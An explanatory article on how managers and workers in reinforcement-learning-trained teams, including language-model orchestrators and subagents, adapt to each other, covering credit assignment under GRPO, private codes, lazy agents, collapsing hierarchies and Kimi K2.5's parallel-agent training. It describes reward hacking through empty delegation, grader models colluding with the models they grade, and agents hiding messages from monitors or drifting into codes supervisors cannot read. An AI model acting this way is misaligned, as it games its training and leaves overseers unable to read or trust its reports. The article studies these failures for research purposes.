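# Manager–worker co-adaptation in language-model teams trained by reinforcement learning

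## What co-adaptation between a manager and its workers means

Manager–worker co-adaptation is the process by which two learning programs, one that sets subtasks and one that carries them out, change to fit each other during training. Some of these changes are ordinary teamwork, but others can be habits that earn a good score only within that pair. The idea comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where managers and workers trained together often ended up using signals with no plain meaning, or one level stopped contributing. Developers now train teams of language models in a similar way, with one model delegating to others, and whether these teams develop the same problems is an open question.

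Co-adaptation matters for oversight because a person who supervises such a team mostly reads the manager's instructions and the workers' reports. Reading them helps only if the words keep their ordinary meaning and the log correctly shows who did what. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, includes both communication that drifts until people can no longer understand it and agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages in innocent-looking text in its list of whole-system failures.

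### Training a team on one score

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and here it is a neural network. For a language model, the action is text, which it produces in small pieces called tokens. Some of that text may call a tool, such as a search engine. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

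When both levels of a hierarchy are language-model agents, the manager is usually called an orchestrator and the worker a subagent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) splits the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which subagent to give the work to, what to write to it, how to combine the results, and when to stop. For example, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned to delegate to as many as 100 subagents.

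The simplest way to train such a team is with a shared reward, one score for the team's result that every member receives. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one to train teams made up of identical copies of one small model, with no fixed leader. A team scores 0 if no member reaches the right answer. If at least one does, the team scores 1 minus a deduction that grows with the number of tokens it used, up to a quarter of a point. A shared reward does not solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent or step deserves the credit.

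A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns scores into learning signals by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt *i* with score *r_i* receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5. Their standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Using one less than the number of rollouts in the standard deviation gives ±0.87 instead, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.) *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, assigns each output's advantage to every token in it. Jha and colleagues extend this to teams by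 assigning the whole team's advantage to every token that any member wrote.

Suppose that in the first rollout one subagent finds the answer, while a second replies "nothing found" without having looked. The team scored 1, so both receive +1. Training makes the empty reply more likely, with the same weight per token as the search that solved the task. In the second rollout, a subagent may do careful work that receives −1 because the orchestrator misreads it.

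A shared reward does not necessarily make subagents idle, however. If the second subagent idles in all four rollouts, its advantages add up to zero, and on average the habit neither grows nor shrinks. Jha and colleagues say that behaviour common to successful and failed teams cancels out. Idleness declines when the missing work would have decided the outcome, and spreads when it happens to coincide with success, for instance because a token penalty favours short replies. If all four rollouts succeed with the same score, every advantage is zero, so training does not correct an idle subagent in a team that always succeeds.

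Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a plain shared reward, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but adds noise from all the other agents to each update. In their experiments on school mathematics problems with a team of nine, agents learned faster from a signal that isolated each one's contribution than from shared reward, and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, they found no clear difference between the two signals. They also prove that the spread of team scores cannot be used to determine which agents contributed, because two teams can have the same agents and the same distribution of scores while a given agent's output affects the expected result in only one of them.

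### Three symptoms, and the teamwork they resemble

A private convention is a use of signals or words that partners trained together understand and an outsider would misread. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a cooking game for testing cooperation between strangers, agents that had trained together signalled to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unknown partner the signal failed, and the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe. In a language-model team, an orchestrator might write "check this briefly" to a subagent that has learned to treat the phrase as "skip the check", and a supervisor reading the log would see nothing odd.

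A collusive shortcut is joint behaviour, deliberate or not, that raises the team's reward without doing the task as intended. Zhang describes a case in which one language model grades the work of another from the same family, and the two can gradually adapt to each other until the grade carries no information about quality.

Degenerate delegation is a division of labour that exists in form only. An orchestrator may stop delegating, or send nearly everything to one subagent that is slightly better than the rest. It may also create subagents that do nothing useful because the reward includes a bonus for parallel work. This last case is also a shortcut, so the categories overlap. The passenger in the GRPO example is another case of degenerate delegation, usually called a lazy agent, meaning a team member that contributes almost nothing yet receives the shared reward. *Unlocking the Power of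 Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) treats lazy agents as a persistent problem both in older multi-agent learning and in language-model teams. In *MARFT*, Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) list inactive agents, unstable training and inefficient communication among the usual results of applying single-agent training to a team unchanged.

Partners that specialise usefully also fit each other, so a good fit alone does not show whether they have developed a private convention. In one task from Jha and colleagues, four agents each hold a private number and the team must return all four in order. Early in training, about half the teams contained a member that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, every member broadcast its number exactly once. These teams succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent earned reward only for its own answer, success was 13%, because agents learned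 to wait for the others and eventually stopped sending anything. The agents learned to broadcast once through joint training and depend on one another to keep doing so, but an outsider could still follow the habit and join in. The experimenters also gave the agents new random names in every episode, which ruled out one kind of private convention, habits tied to a particular teammate.

The dividing line, then, is whether the behaviour would survive a competent newcomer who takes the words at face value.

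### A game with two words

A small game shows how a private convention can arise without anything going wrong in training. A manager sees one of two equally likely tasks, a search or a calculation, and sends the worker one of two words, "search" or "calculate". The worker sees only the word and chooses which task to do. Both receive a reward of 1 if the worker does the task the manager saw, and 0 otherwise.

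A manager and its worker can coordinate perfectly using either the ordinary code, in which "search" means search and "calculate" means calculate, or a reversed code, in which the two meanings are swapped. Both codes score 1 in self-play, where each agent is paired with its partner from the same training run, so the reward does not favour the ordinary meanings.

Let *p* be the probability that the manager uses the words in their ordinary sense, and *q* the probability that the worker reads them that way. The team succeeds when both are ordinary or both are reversed, so the expected score is

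pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and raising *p* changes that score at the rate 2q − 1. If the worker reads the words in the ordinary sense more than half the time, training pushes the manager towards ordinary use. If the worker does so less than half the time, training pushes the manager away from it. The same holds for the worker with *p* and *q* exchanged. Each side moves towards whatever its partner already tends to do, and this is co-adaptation in its barest form.

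Agents that start without language begin near one half, and chance decides which code they settle on. A manager from one run and a worker from another therefore share a code half the time, scoring 1, and clash half the time, scoring 0. Their cross-play score averages 0.5, although every run scores 1 on its own. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same arithmetic for robots that must avoid each other. Each pair learns to swerve left or to swerve right, and robots from separate runs crash half the time. The loss is larger in the paper's other example, where two players must pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Joint training settles on one of the nine, so players from separate runs match with probability one in nine and average about 0.11, when both pulling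 the tenth lever would have guaranteed 0.9.

For a distinction as plain as search versus calculate, language models might begin with *p* and *q* both at 0.95 rather than one half. The pair then already scores about 0.91, and training pushes both sides further towards ordinary usage. This is a reason to expect less trouble than in the older experiments. It is a weaker reason for instructions with no settled meaning (how many sources does "thoroughly" call for?), where the starting point is closer to one half. Agents that start with human language can also drift away from it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had first learned to communicate in human language drifted substantially once training switched to a non-linguistic task reward.

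The game also allows degenerate delegation. If the manager always sends "search" and the worker ignores the word and guesses, the pair scores 0.5, and neither can do better by changing alone. If the worker can see the task for itself, the log still contains the manager's instructions, but the team scores 1 whatever they are.

### Telling the cases apart

A team can get a perfect score in all of these situations, so researchers have to change something and see what happens to tell them apart. They have four main ways to do this.

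One test for co-adaptation is to swap the partner and compare the self-play score with the cross-play score. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, recommend this as an easy check, because if separate runs of the same method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with people. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent runs did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run. A drop in score may reflect co-adaptation, but the new partner may also simply be less skilled. The absence of a drop is ambiguous too when all the runs start from the same language model. Two runs that both begin with *q* slightly below one half will both tend to learn the reversed code, so swapping partners between them will tend not to lower the score.

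Researchers can also remove a message or reword it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, show why the final score is no substitute. They let agents answer questions independently, froze those answers, and then had each agent reconsider, either with no message or with another agent's full reasoning in view. On a set of medical exam questions the estimated accuracy after reconsidering was 70.3% without messages and 70.9% with them, which looks like no effect at all. Underneath, messages changed a great deal:

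| After reconsidering | No message | Full reasoning from the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong agent, paired with a right one, corrects itself | 7% | 80% |
| Right agent, paired with a wrong one, keeps its answer | 98% | 42% |

The gains and the losses nearly cancelled. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that exchange internal numerical states instead of words, and recommends controlled message comparisons over a single end-task score. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses a finer version of the test, re-running a team from the same point with an alternative message and comparing the outcomes. Removing a message shows whether it matters to the receiver, but testing whether the receiver reads it in its ordinary sense requires replacing it with a paraphrase. A receiver that reads the message that way should act the same on the paraphrase,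 while one that shares a private code with the sender may not.

Comparisons with fixed workers measure how much of a team's gain depends on both sides having changed. A researcher can pair the trained manager with the original, untrained workers, or train a second manager whose workers never change. If the gain disappears with the original workers, it depended on what the workers had learned. They may have learned to interpret the manager's wording in a way specific to that team, or they may have become better at the task. Telling these apart requires a test that rewords the manager's instructions.

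The remaining comparison is with a single agent on the same budget, because a team makes more attempts and can look cooperative for that reason alone. Jha and colleagues compared their teams with the same number of independent agents searching a maze, counting a success if any one of them found the exit. Teams of six beat six independent agents by about seven percentage points. With four agents, the lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and without prior training on demonstrations there was no significant lead. Yet switching off messages in the four-agent teams, while keeping the shared reward, lowered the success rate by 19 points, so the messages did help. If a single agent does equally well, the delegation may be superficial, or the task may never have needed a team.

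### Who learns, and when

How far two agents can adapt to each other depends on which of them are trained. In frozen-worker training, which Zhang describes as the cheapest and most common arrangement, only the manager learns. In the two-word game, this fixes *q*. If the worker reads plainly, the manager can do well only by writing plainly, and the two cannot develop a new code. The manager can still pick up phrasings that happen to work on that one worker, or learn to delegate badly or not at all.

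Joint training updates the orchestrator and the subagents in the same run, so both *p* and *q* change and the pair can in principle reach any code that scores well. Zhang notes that joint training tends to be unstable unless the algorithm normalises each agent's advantages separately.

Alternating training updates one agent while the other stays fixed, then swaps them. DEPART trains a planner and an executor this way. Each stage resembles frozen-worker training, which makes the learning problem more stable. Over many rounds, however, both agents can drift from their starting points, and small adjustments made by one agent at a time can add up to a shared habit.

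Finally, one set of weights can play both roles. In MATPO, the same model acts as planner under one prompt and as worker under another, with a separate advantage for each role. Every update therefore changes both partners, and whatever the model learns about writing instructions is stored in the same network that reads them. Swapping in an unfamiliar partner is also harder, because the run produces only one model and the replacement has to come from another run, an earlier checkpoint or a different model.

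## What joint training does to managers and workers that start without language

Before language-model teams, researchers mostly trained hierarchies from random starting weights, on video games, mazes and simulated robots. The manager in such a system sends its worker a list of numbers or picks a skill by its index, and neither signal has a meaning until training gives it one. These manager–worker hierarchies go back to the feudal reinforcement learning of Dayan and Hinton (1993), which the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes as managers setting subgoals that workers learn to reach. Some of the failures in these systems come from having a manager, while others can happen to any agents that learn together from a shared score.

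### Goals without meaning

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) built a manager and a worker to play Atari games and explore 3D mazes. The manager learns an abstract space, compresses what it sees into a point in that space, and sets a direction in the space as the goal. The worker takes the goal as an input and chooses the button presses.

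The manager and worker form one differentiable network, so an algorithm can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter the worker's actions. Conventional training would score those actions and pass corrections back through the worker into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against this because it would deprive the manager's goals of "any semantic meaning". The goal would be just another layer of the network, and training would set it to whatever numbers made the worker act well. A goal pointing left could make the worker go right if the worker had learned to respond that way.

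They gave the two levels separate learning signals instead. The manager learns from the game's reward alone, by comparing its goal *g* with the direction in which the agent actually travelled over the next ten steps:

change to the manager = (return − expected return) × gradient of cos(s_{t+10} − s_t, g_t)

Here *s* is the agent's position in the abstract space, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. If the ten steps went better than expected, the goal shifts towards the direction travelled, and otherwise it shifts away. The worker maximises the game's return plus a weighted bonus for moving in the direction of the manager's recent goals. The design leaves out the constant term that would let the worker ignore the manager's input.

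Dayan and Hinton had wanted to hide the game's reward from the worker completely. When Vezhnevets and colleagues tried this, the system scored worse than when the worker received both the game's reward and the bonus, but better than the same network trained through the worker's gradient with no bonus. The comparison measured only scores, so it supports using separate signals to raise scores but does not show that the other network's goals had lost their meaning.

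There is more direct evidence that the full system's goals did mean something. The researchers held a single goal fixed for a whole episode of Seaquest, a submarine game, and watched the worker. One goal sent the submarine up for air. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, two of the learned goals matched the ladder and the key, which other researchers had earlier chosen by hand as subgoals. However, these meanings apply only within one run's abstract space, and a worker from another run would have learned a different space. Another overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that feudal networks do not guarantee a goal space that allows the best behaviour.

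Engineers can avoid the uncertainty by fixing the meaning of goals in advance. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a method for simulated robots in which the manager sets each goal as a desired change in the position of the robot's body and joints. The worker's reward depends on how closely the robot's actual change matches the goal. The paper reports substantially better results than with learned goals, and a person can also read the goals.

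### Hierarchies that collapse into one level

An option is a skill with its own policy and a rule for when to stop. A manager picks an option, which controls the agent until the rule ends it, and then the manager picks again. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to learn the options' policies and stopping rules together with the manager's choices, using only the task reward.

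Vezhnevets and colleagues say that options trained jointly with a manager tend towards one of two trivial solutions. Either one option solves the whole task and leaves the manager nothing to decide, or the manager changes options at every step. Nachum and colleagues describe the same two outcomes.

The reward depends on the agent's actions and not on which level chose them, so the objective allows one capable option to play the entire game. It also allows the manager to choose afresh at every step, which can produce any behaviour. Bacon and colleagues saw their options get shorter during training and said this was to be expected, because single actions are in theory enough to solve any task of this kind.

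The drift towards short options comes from how the stopping rule learns. At each step, training compares Q, the value of continuing the current option, with V, the value of letting the manager choose again. Stopping becomes more likely if the difference A = Q − V is negative, and less likely if it is positive. But when the manager always picks the best option, V is the largest Q, so A can never be positive. Suppose one option is worth 10 and another 9.8. A is −0.2 while the weaker option runs, which makes stopping more likely, and 0 while the better one runs, which leaves the probability unchanged. Value estimates fluctuate during training, so most options look second best at some point, and the probability of stopping them rises and never falls back. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) proves that if the manager and the stopping rule use the same value estimates, training moves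 the stopping rule towards one that stops every option at every step.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) countered this with a deliberation cost, a fixed penalty η for each switch. The penalty means the stopping rule is trained on A + η instead of A. With η at 0.3, the weaker option in the example goes from −0.2 to +0.1, so training now lengthens it. Without the penalty, the probability of stopping in the paper's Atari games soon rose to 100%. With it, options in the maze game Amidar lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections, where there was a decision to make. In the game Hero, one version of the penalty raised the final score from 2,625 to 20,100 at η = 0.02, but the score was only 13,490 at η = 0.03.

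The size of the charge therefore needs tuning, but the task reward cannot be used to tune it. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) show in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* that a system that learns the charge by maximising its return will set it to zero, because a charge can only lower the return. They instead train the charge to match the amount by which the current option beats the best alternative. In the example, the charge would be 0.2 while the better option runs and zero while the weaker one does. After the target moved in a simulated pinball game, this method succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed charge.

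Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* that a different objective can remove the pressure towards collapse. Each option in their system has its own reward, which the researchers supply in most experiments. There is no learned stopping rule. The manager chooses an option and how long to run it, from a menu of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Running an option once for eight steps or twice for four steps each earns the manager the same reward, apart from discounting. The objective also contains an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, so it favours using the different lengths about equally. Henaff and colleagues did not see the collapse in their experiments, including one on 30 billion frames of the dungeon game NetHack. The argument assumes that deciding more often brings no benefit. If new information often makes a change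 of plan worthwhile, the task reward still favours short options.

A collapsed hierarchy can also look like a success. In one version of a four-room maze, Liu and Jing found that increasing the number of options from one to eight cut the expected steps to the goal from 962.5 to 117.4. When they forced every option to stop after a single step, which removes the hierarchy in time, the same increase cut the expected steps almost as much, from 963.2 to 122.5.

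The extra workers, or options, improved the score by serving as backups, without any useful division of labour. When the maze's random jumps were most disruptive, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of locations, however many options there were. But the share of locations where every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. When Liu and Jing added random exploration during training, a single option needed only 36.5 steps.

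This kind of collapse is specific to hierarchies, because it needs one level that decides when the other acts.

### Experience that goes out of date

A manager's only action is to set a goal, and the result depends on a worker that keeps changing. The manager can therefore set the same goal in the same situation and get a markedly different outcome, as *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) explains. Every agent in a jointly trained team has this problem to some degree, since its teammates are learning too, but it is worse for a manager because a manager acts only through the worker.

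The problem is most serious for methods that store and reuse old experience, as HIRO does to reduce the number of robot trials it needs. Suppose that early in training the manager requests a move of two metres, and the clumsy worker moves only one. The stored record pairs a two-metre request with the consequences of moving one metre. Once the worker has learned to walk properly, training on that record teaches the manager the wrong consequences for a two-metre request.

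HIRO corrects this by replacing the recorded goal with the one that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the recorded actions, which in this example is about one metre. In practice, it compares ten candidates (the original goal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change) and keeps the one for which the current worker's actions come closest to those recorded. A rival method, HAC, replaces the goal with the position that the worker reached. *Guided Cooperation* argues that this goal fits the old worker and not the current one.

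Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed coupling the two levels more closely. Early in training, a manager with a separate reward cannot tell a bad goal from a good one that its worker is not yet able to reach. They therefore added a share of the worker's expected return, J_w, to the manager's own, J_m:

new manager objective = J_m + λJ_w

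They also let the worker's corrections pass back through the goal to the manager, which Vezhnevets and colleagues had blocked. But the worker still earns its reward by meeting the stated goal, so the goal does not become an arbitrary internal signal.

In a task where a four-legged robot gathers apples and avoids bombs, the best average return was 4.10 with λ at 0.01 and 3.04 for the same kind of hierarchy with λ at zero. The worker's behaviour also changed less from the manager's point of view, which gave the manager a more stable learning target. Larger values of λ slowed or stopped training, which Kreidieh and colleagues attribute to the worker's signal overpowering the manager's. A large λ also rewards the manager for setting goals that the worker would have reached anyway, which would be degenerate delegation.

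### Teammates that stop contributing

Lazy agents can appear without any manager. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in small mazes on a single team reward. In a simple experiment, one learner controlled both agents using their combined observations, and one agent ended up active while the other was idle.

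They trace this to exploration. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's attempts to learn interfere with it and lower the team's score, so training discourages those attempts. They give the example of a two-player football team trained on the number of goals it scores. If the better player scores from three shots in ten and the weaker player from one in ten, each shot the weaker player takes in the other's place lowers the team's score by 0.2 goals on average. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot and never gets the practice to improve.

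Under GRPO, an idle subagent can receive credit because it happened to be idle when the team succeeded. The footballer's case is harder to fix, because the weaker player's shots really do lead to fewer goals, so accurate credit assignment would still discourage it from shooting. Sharing one network between the players helps more directly, because both can then use whatever either learns about shooting.

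Training each agent separately on the team reward creates a different problem. An agent may get a reward for something its teammate did out of sight, and it has no way of telling that its own action was irrelevant. Sunehag and colleagues addressed this with value decomposition, which approximates the team's expected return as a sum:

Q_team ≈ Q₁(what agent 1 has seen, its action) + Q₂(what agent 2 has seen, its action)

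Training corrects the total using the team reward, and each agent then acts to maximise its own term. On the two-player tasks, this method worked much better than central control or separate learners, particularly when the agents shared weights and could exchange information.

### Codes that only one partner can read

A sender, a receiver and a shared reward are also enough for agents to learn to cooperate almost perfectly in a code that is useless with any other partner. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained a simulated aircraft to guide a ground vehicle to a goal in one of four sectors. The aircraft can see which sector contains the goal, and at each decision it can send the vehicle one of four symbols. The two machines cannot touch, so these symbols are the only link between them.

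The researchers trained 25 pairs from different random starting points and tested all 600 combinations of agents from two different pairs. Agents succeeded at a rate of 0.980 with their own partners and 0.144 with agents from other pairs. The second rate was lower than the 0.242 achieved by a hand-written controller that followed a fixed rule and used no messages.

If the pairs had only given the four sectors different names, then swapping the symbols around would restore cooperation. Chauhan and Bera looked for the best such translation:

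| Translation between the two codes | Share of the lost success recovered |
|---|---|
| One fixed swap of symbols | 17.3% |
| A swap that varies with context | 14.7% |
| Shuffled control, which should destroy any real match | 8.6% |

The shuffled control also recovered some of the gap, so part of the gain from the real translations is probably an artefact. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the gap remained under the best translation found. The context-dependent version was not tested fairly, because episodes end when the vehicle reaches the goal. This left almost no data for two of the four contexts, so their translations were largely fitted to noise.

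The codes probably differ in what they describe as well as in which symbols they use. On average, the messages carried roughly equal amounts of information about the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle had to steer. If one pair's symbols stand mostly for sectors and another's mostly for steering directions, renaming the symbols won't turn one code into the other.

Other-play, the remedy proposed by Hu and colleagues, changes the training objective so that arbitrary conventions stop paying. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the score that two policies achieve together. Other-play maximises an average:

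E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, such as exchanging two colours in a card game. A convention that relies on particular labels fails under most relabellings. In the ten-lever game, the nine best levers are interchangeable, so a pair that settles on one of them averages only about 0.11 under relabelling. Training therefore leads the pair to choose the slightly worse tenth lever, which no relabelling swaps with another. In the card game Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with partners from separate runs, and preliminary tests with human partners suggested the same.

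Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries beforehand. Treutlein and colleagues later showed that separate runs can also settle on incompatible policies that score equally well under other-play. Other-play also cannot create a language from interchangeable symbols. In the two-word signalling game, if swapping the words counts as a symmetry, every pair of policies averages 0.5 and the message is useless.

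### What changes with a pretrained language model

Words that already have meanings are not interchangeable. For agents that begin with English, ordinary English usage therefore stands out much as the tenth lever does, without any special training objective.

Starting with a competent listener also makes it easier to find a working code. Chauhan and Bera ran a harder task in which two robot arms moved a shared object and only one of them could see the target. Teams that learned a code from scratch had a success rate of 0.562, not significantly better than the 0.494 achieved without communication. When training started instead from the weights of a team whose receiver already understood a hand-written code, the success rate rose to 0.857. They conclude that the channel could carry a good code and training could preserve one, but discovering one through reinforcement learning was difficult.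 The gain is somewhat inflated because the second set of runs also inherited trained movement skills and had twice as much training in total.

A pretrained subagent is a listener of this kind. It can follow many instructions before joint training begins, so when a task fails, the orchestrator is more likely to learn that the instruction was bad. Stale experience should also matter less, at least when training uses fresh rollouts, as GRPO normally does. But the orchestrator must still keep adjusting if its subagents are learning at the same time.

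Identical copies of a model start out equally skilled, but their skills can diverge later if the agents have separate weights or if their roles give them different tools and information.

Language does not obviously protect against collapse. Options shrank because one level could do the work of both, and a capable orchestrator can likewise often complete a task alone. The deliberation cost penalized handing control back to the manager, whereas a token penalty discourages calling a subagent and so gives the orchestrator a reason to do the work itself.

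## Kimi K2.5: training the orchestrator while the subagents stay fixed

In January 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with a mode called Agent Swarm, in which the model creates subagents as it works and splits the job among them. Moonshot trained this mode with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), a large-scale case of frozen-worker training. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes two ways delegation can go wrong under PARL, even though the subagents don't learn.

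### Only the orchestrator learns

The orchestrator has the usual tools, such as web search and code execution, and two more for delegation. One creates a subagent from a name and a written description of its role, and the other sends that subagent a written task. Many subagents can work at once. Each has its own tools and returns a single message when it finishes.

The subagents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through its training. Moonshot treats a subagent's reply as an observation, like a page returned by a search engine, and trains the orchestrator only on the text that the orchestrator wrote. It calculates advantages as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

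In the earlier GRPO example, a subagent replied "nothing found" without looking. Training cannot reinforce that behavior here because it does not update the subagents' weights. But if the team succeeded, the orchestrator would still get credit for creating that subagent, so it can learn to create subagents that contribute nothing.

Moonshot gives two reasons for not training both levels together. Credit would be ambiguous, because whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents worked well. Training would also be unstable. Fixing the subagents avoids a problem in older hierarchies, where managers had to learn while their workers' behavior kept changing. The design also limits private conventions, though Moonshot does not give this as a reason and reports no test for them.

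Keeping the subagents fixed does not fully solve credit assignment. An orchestrator that creates twenty subagents receives one score for all twenty decisions. Zhang argues that ordinary rollouts cannot isolate what one decision contributed, because they never show how the same attempt would have gone without it.

Moonshot did replace the subagents during training, starting with small ones to save computing power and later switching to larger ones. It does not report a later stage in which the subagents learn alongside the orchestrator.

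### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

In the first failure, which Moonshot AI calls serial collapse, the orchestrator could delegate but falls back on doing everything itself. The company's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, describes this failure as common. The second failure, spurious parallelism, is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The orchestrator creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, because the reward includes a bonus for creating them.

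The PARL reward has one term for the task and one for each failure:

r_PARL = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the solution, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone and 40% of the time when it delegates, because it is still clumsy at dividing work. Let both weights be 0.2, and let r_parallel be 1 whenever the orchestrator creates subagents and 0 otherwise. (Moonshot has not published its weights or the exact formula for r_parallel.)

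| Strategy | Task reward only | With r_parallel | With both added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delegate real subtasks, 90% of which finish | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Work alone, and create subagents whose subtasks never finish | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Work alone, and create subagents with trivial subtasks that always finish | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With the task reward alone, training discourages delegation before the orchestrator has practiced enough to do it well. This is serial collapse. Adding r_parallel rewards delegation, but it rewards empty delegation even more. Adding r_finish makes real delegation score higher than creating subtasks that never finish, but not higher than creating trivial ones. An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by asking ten subagents to reply "OK". Moonshot does not explain how it judges whether a subtask is complete,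 so it is hard to say how easy this would have been in practice.

The choice of tasks helps close the gap. Moonshot wrote training prompts that are hard for a single agent to finish within its step limit, such as searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. If working alone succeeds only 10% of the time on such tasks, the last strategy in the table earns 0.50, less than the 0.78 for real delegation.

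The weights have to fall to zero because the bonuses would otherwise distort the finished model. Suppose that on a short task the orchestrator succeeds 90% of the time alone and 80% of the time with subagents. With both bonuses in full, delegating earns up to 1.20 and working alone earns 0.90, so the model would learn to delegate even though it succeeds more often alone. Without the bonuses, working alone earns the higher reward. Moonshot says the aim is for the final model to optimise the task itself.

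Moonshot plots accuracy and average parallelism during training, and both rise smoothly. The only evidence for either failure is Moonshot's own description, which gives no counts or example logs. Moonshot also does not report what happened when it left out one of the added terms. But the explanation for the failures does not depend on the subagents learning anything, since every entry in the table above assumes workers that never change. Degenerate delegation can arise when a single learner is trained on a reward that favours it, so finding it in a jointly trained team does not show that the manager and workers have adapted to each other.

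### Critical steps

The two bonuses are not the only pressure towards parallel work. Moonshot also limits each attempt by its critical steps, a count of the steps that have to happen one after another. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of subagents that run side by side. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

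critical steps = Σ over stages *t* of ( S_main(t) + max over *i* of S_sub,i(t) )

S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, and S_sub,i is the number subagent *i* takes. Suppose a job has one stage, and the orchestrator takes one step to assign the work. In the third plan below, the other 29 subagents take one step each.

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One worker takes 30 steps | 1 + 30 = 31 | 31 |
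| Three workers take 10 steps each | 1 + 10 = 11 | 31 |
| Thirty workers, of which one takes 30 steps | 1 + 30 = 31 | 60 |

Under a limit of 20 critical steps, only the second plan can finish. An orchestrator that did all 30 steps itself would also exceed the limit. The limit does not depend on λ₁, so it can keep the orchestrator delegating after the bonuses are gone.

The calculation supports the claim that extra workers bring little benefit unless they shorten the longest branch. This is weaker than Zhang's description of the measure as penalising false parallelism, and closer to Moonshot's own wording. The first and third plans have the same critical-step count, although the third includes 29 workers that contribute nothing. If the orchestrator learned to create spare subagents while λ₁ was still positive, the critical-step limit would not train it to stop later. Neither would the task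 reward, as long as the spare subagents did no harm.

### How much the swarm helped

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp questions take long web research to answer, and WideSearch tasks require tables of many separate facts. Moonshot built the third benchmark itself, with tasks designed to reward parallel work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
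|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm's 17.8-point lead on BrowseComp shrinks to 3.5 points in a fairer comparison. For the single agent's original score of 60.6, Moonshot counted every attempt that exceeded the context limit as a failure. When it let the agent discard its history on reaching a threshold and continue, the score rose to 74.9. The smaller lead is based on single runs, although the swarm also used far fewer critical steps. Moonshot gives no similar comparison for the other two benchmarks. It describes the swarm as a kind of context management, because each subagent keeps its own working notes and passes back only what the orchestrator needs.

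The comparison also does not hold total work equal. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, while each subagent could take 100, so ten subagents could make about a thousand tool calls. The 15-step limit makes it hard for the orchestrator to do the research alone, so the BrowseComp result is poor evidence on whether serial collapse would return without such limits.

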